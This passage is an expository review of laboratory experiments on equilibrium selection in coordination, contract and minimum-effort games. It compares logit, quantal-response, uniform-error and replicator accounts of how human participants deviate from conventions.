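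Participants chose the best reply to the previous period's play about 92% of the time. Deviations became rarer over the 200 periods but were frequent enough to end conventions. Play moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session, and 27 times in one session.

Lim and Neary found that people deviated less often when the best reply paid more, but that the payoff from the deviation itself had no effect. This contradicts the logit rule and every other rule based on additive payoff disturbances, because under those rules only the difference between the two payoffs matters. It also contradicts regular quantal response, which requires an action to become more likely when its payoff rises. The result is closer to the earlier imitation model, in which players reconsider when they are dissatisfied with what they earn.

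However, the design makes these two effects hard to separate. For a member of the 11-player group, each additional person choosing a raises a's payoff by 3 and lowers b's by 2.3. So within one group, as long as the best reply stays the same, neither payoff changes without the other. The regression can separate their effects only by comparing groups, versions of the game, or situations with different best replies, and these may differ in other ways too.

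The evidence that deviations were deliberate is clearer. When a was the best reply in the first version, the group that preferred b deviated 21% of the time, and the group that preferred a only 2%. When b was the best reply, the rates were 9% and 16%, respectively. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while those who had just played a best reply deviated 3% to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome.

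People who keep deviating can accumulate until the others switch. A calculation that uses the average error rate and treats errors as independent would therefore overestimate how long the population takes to switch.

### Contract games and bargaining norms

In a contract game, members of two populations meet in pairs, and each names a division of the gains from working together. If they name the same division, each gets the agreed share; otherwise both get nothing. Any division that gives both sides something can become a convention.

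In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues combine two assumptions about errors. Deviations may be uniform or logit, and either unrestricted or intentional, meaning that deviators never demand less than their best reply would give them. Each of the four combinations leads to a different long-run norm in large populations. The table applies their formulas to an example in which the second side gets 8 − 0.08t² if the first gets t, so the first can get at most 10 and the second at most 8.

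| Deviations | Long-run norm | First side gets | Second side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, unrestricted | Kalai–Smorodinsky: both get the same fraction of their maximum | 6.18 | 4.94 |
| Uniform, intentional | Nash: the product of the payoffs is largest | 5.77 | 5.33 |
| Logit, unrestricted | Logit bargaining solution | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Logit, intentional | Egalitarian: both get the same payoff | 5.54 | 5.54 |

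With intentional deviations, a convention is most likely to end because members of one side ask for slightly more. The other side gives up very little by agreeing, so it switches once about half of the first side is asking for more. Under logit choice, the chance of this happening then depends mainly on how much the deviators lose when they fail to reach an agreement. People who currently earn little lose little, so the poorer side is more likely to end the convention. The hardest convention to leave is the one in which the poorer side earns as much as possible, which here is equal division.

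With unrestricted deviations, people can also ask for nothing, which offers the other side its maximum payoff. It takes fewer such deviations to tempt the other side away from a convention that gives it only a small fraction of that maximum. When mistakes are uniform, the most durable convention therefore gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum payoffs. Under logit choice, deviations are also less likely the more they lose the deviator. Together, these effects can make a side worse off when its maximum rises, because a high maximum makes that side easier to tempt away from conventions in which it does well.

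In the experiment, 100 participants played for 200 periods in five sessions, with ten people on each side in every session. They could choose among five contracts. Participants knew their own payoffs but not the other side's, so they could not apply a norm of fairness from outside the laboratory. More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 could be interpreted as intentional.

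People also deviated more often when their best reply paid less. When the best reply was the contract closest to the Nash solution, for example, the richer side deviated 2% of the time and the poorer side 11%. When the poorer side deviated, it almost always demanded more.

Uniform mistakes explain neither pattern, and ordinary logit choice does not explain why people mostly demanded more. The evidence therefore favours intentional, payoff-dependent errors. It does not show whether people respond to the loss from a deviation or to their current payoff, because deviating from an established contract earns almost nothing, so the loss nearly equals the current payoff.

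Hwang and colleagues extrapolate from individual errors to conclude that the egalitarian division is the most likely long-run norm of the four. Three of the five sessions settled on the contract closest to the Nash solution, and only one on the egalitarian contract. Two hundred periods were too few to show which convention would prevail in the long run.

### When effort becomes more costly

In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort level and earns the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort. If c is between 0 and 1, any common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone raises effort by one unit loses c, and one who alone lowers it by one unit loses 1 − c. Changing c within this range does not change the set of pure equilibria.

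Goeree and Holt tested whether changing the cost of effort changes behaviour. Sixty students at the University of Virginia, in six sessions of ten, played in random pairs for ten periods. They could choose any effort from 110 to 170, with payoffs in cents. The cost per unit of effort was ¼ in three sessions and ¾ in the other three. Efforts at the two costs were similar at first but clearly different by the fifth period.

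| | Cost ¼ | Cost ¾ |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort in the last three periods | 159 | 126 |
| Standard deviation | 11 | 14 |
| Average in logit equilibrium at λ = 0.135 | 154 | 126 |
| Standard deviation in logit equilibrium | 12 | 12 |

Logit equilibrium predicts this difference because c determines which errors are expensive. Let F(e) be the share of players whose effort is below e, and f(e) the corresponding density. A player who raises effort slightly above e raises the minimum with probability 1 − F(e) and pays c for the extra effort. Under logit choice, the density therefore changes at the rate

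f′(e) = λ·f(e)·(1 − F(e) − c).

The density is highest where F(e) = 1 − c, so 75% of players choose less than the most common effort when the cost is ¼, and 25% do when it is ¾. When the cost of effort is low, players err more often by choosing too much effort than too little, which makes high effort safer for everyone else.

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, prove that the minimum-effort game has a unique logit equilibrium, although it has a continuum of Nash equilibria. Players do not need to calculate this equilibrium to reach it. In a later model by Anderson and colleagues, players gradually move their effort in whichever direction currently raises their expected payoff, with random disturbances, and in this game their efforts eventually follow the logit distribution.

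Goeree and Holt point out that the result contradicts models in which players copy others or best-respond to the effort they last observed, because c has no effect in those models. But players who best-respond to the whole distribution of efforts do react to c. If efforts are initially spread evenly from 110 to 170, the best reply is 155 at the low cost and 125 at the high cost, close to the observed averages. A lower cost also enlarges the basin of attraction of high effort under replicator dynamics. Efforts remained spread out, which favours quantal response over these alternatives. In two further sessions of twenty periods, average effort did not keep moving towards the limits after about period 7.

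A stricter test is to predict other games without estimating λ again. With three players and costs of 0.1 and 0.5, logit equilibrium predicted average efforts of 154 and 129. The high-cost session ended close to the prediction, but in the low-cost session everyone reached the upper limit and stayed there. Goeree and Holt also ran four sessions in which the group's middle effort replaced the minimum:

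| Cost | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The predictions get the order right but underestimate how far behaviour moves towards the extremes. We would expect this if precision increased once a group started to agree.

Group size also affects the prediction. With n players, vanishing noise leads to the highest effort if nc is below 1 and the lowest if it is above 1. This fits the best-known experiments, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), with groups of 14 to 16. When effort was free, 96% of participants ended at the highest level, but when it cost ½, more than three quarters ended at the lowest. The rule depends on linear payoffs. *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* shows that with quadratic payoffs, vanishing noise leads to the most efficient equilibrium even when the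 minimum effort determines payoffs.

Julian Romero tested for hysteresis in *The effect of hysteresis on equilibrium selection in coordination games* by having groups play minimum-effort games while the cost of effort gradually rose or fell. At a cost of ½, players chose high effort significantly more often if the cost had risen to that level than if it had fallen to it.

A single logit equilibrium cannot explain two different outcomes at the same cost. But if players can choose only high or low effort, logit dynamics at high precision, replicator dynamics and best reply with rare uniform mistakes can all explain both outcomes. Romero's result therefore favours none of these three over the others, though it shows that a prediction for one set of payoffs can fail if it leaves out the group's history.

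### A test in continuous time

*Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Stephenson, 2018) tested evolutionary models in a game where players could change their actions at any moment and earned money continuously. Attackers and defenders each chose one of two targets. Attackers wanted to avoid the defenders, defenders wanted to meet the attackers, and players in both populations also gained from choosing the same target as others in their own population. The strength of this last incentive, C, was zero, weak or strong.

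In all three versions, the only Nash equilibrium is an even split in both populations, and logit equilibrium also predicts an even split. Under best-response dynamics, any positive C makes the even split unstable and leads to cycles, but under logit dynamics it remains stable if C is small enough. Near an even split, when the share of a population choosing one target rises slightly, the incentive to match one's own population raises the probability of choosing that target by λC/2 times the rise. The even split is therefore stable if λC is below 2.

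Behaviour stayed close to the even split when C was zero or weak but moved far from it when C was strong, and it showed significant cycles in all three versions. Participants often switched to the target with the lower payoff, which cannot happen in error-free models such as best-response dynamics or imitation of better-paid players. The evidence favours logit dynamics over replicator-type adjustment. It also shows that solving for the logit equilibrium is not enough to predict behaviour, because that equilibrium may be unstable. The game has only one equilibrium, so the experiment does not test equilibrium selection.

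Stephenson also cites an experiment on hawk–dove games in which people chose the aggressive action less often than replicator dynamics predicts. Logit dynamics correctly predicted the direction of the difference.

### Noise in perceiving the game

If noise comes from how people perceive a game, precision may depend on the games they are used to. Frydman and Nunnari (2021), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested this idea with a game like the stag hunt. Two players decide whether to invest. The payoff advantage of investing is 63 − θ if the other player invests and 47 − θ if not, so θ corresponds to the value of a hare. When θ is between 47 and 63, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest.

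In their model, players see θ on the screen but process it imprecisely, with greater accuracy for values they encounter often. Each player is also unsure how the other has perceived θ. This uncertainty leaves a single equilibrium, in which players invest if they perceive θ to be below some threshold. When noise is small, a player at the threshold thinks the other is about equally likely to invest or not, so the threshold is close to 55, the value above which not investing replaces investing as the risk-dominant choice. Noisy perception can thus select the risk-dominant equilibrium in a single encounter, without a population that learns or drifts between conventions.

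An experiment tested this account against quantal response. Participants played 300 rounds with random partners and a new value of θ each time. θ varied widely for half of the participants and little for the other half. In a standard quantal response model, only the current payoffs matter, so both groups should behave alike at the same θ. Instead, the group with widely varying values chose more erratically. Frydman and Nunnari (2025) report in a later version that people coordinated more often when θ came from the narrower distribution.

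An analyst could fit this result by estimating a separate λ for each group, but the logit model does not explain why λ would differ. In both groups, people invested less often as θ rose, so they responded to payoffs, unlike players whose error rate is uniform. The result therefore favours payoff-sensitive errors but not a fixed logit precision. It is also another reason why an estimate of λ may not apply in other settings, even with identical payoffs.

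In a second experiment, participants faced a computer whose strategy they knew, so they didn't have to guess what another person would do. They still made errors. Frydman and Nunnari estimate that imprecise processing of payoffs accounts for about half of the noise in the original experiment, and attribute the rest to other sources of uncertainty about what the opponent will do. A single estimate of λ combines both kinds of noise, but better information about other players would reduce only the second.
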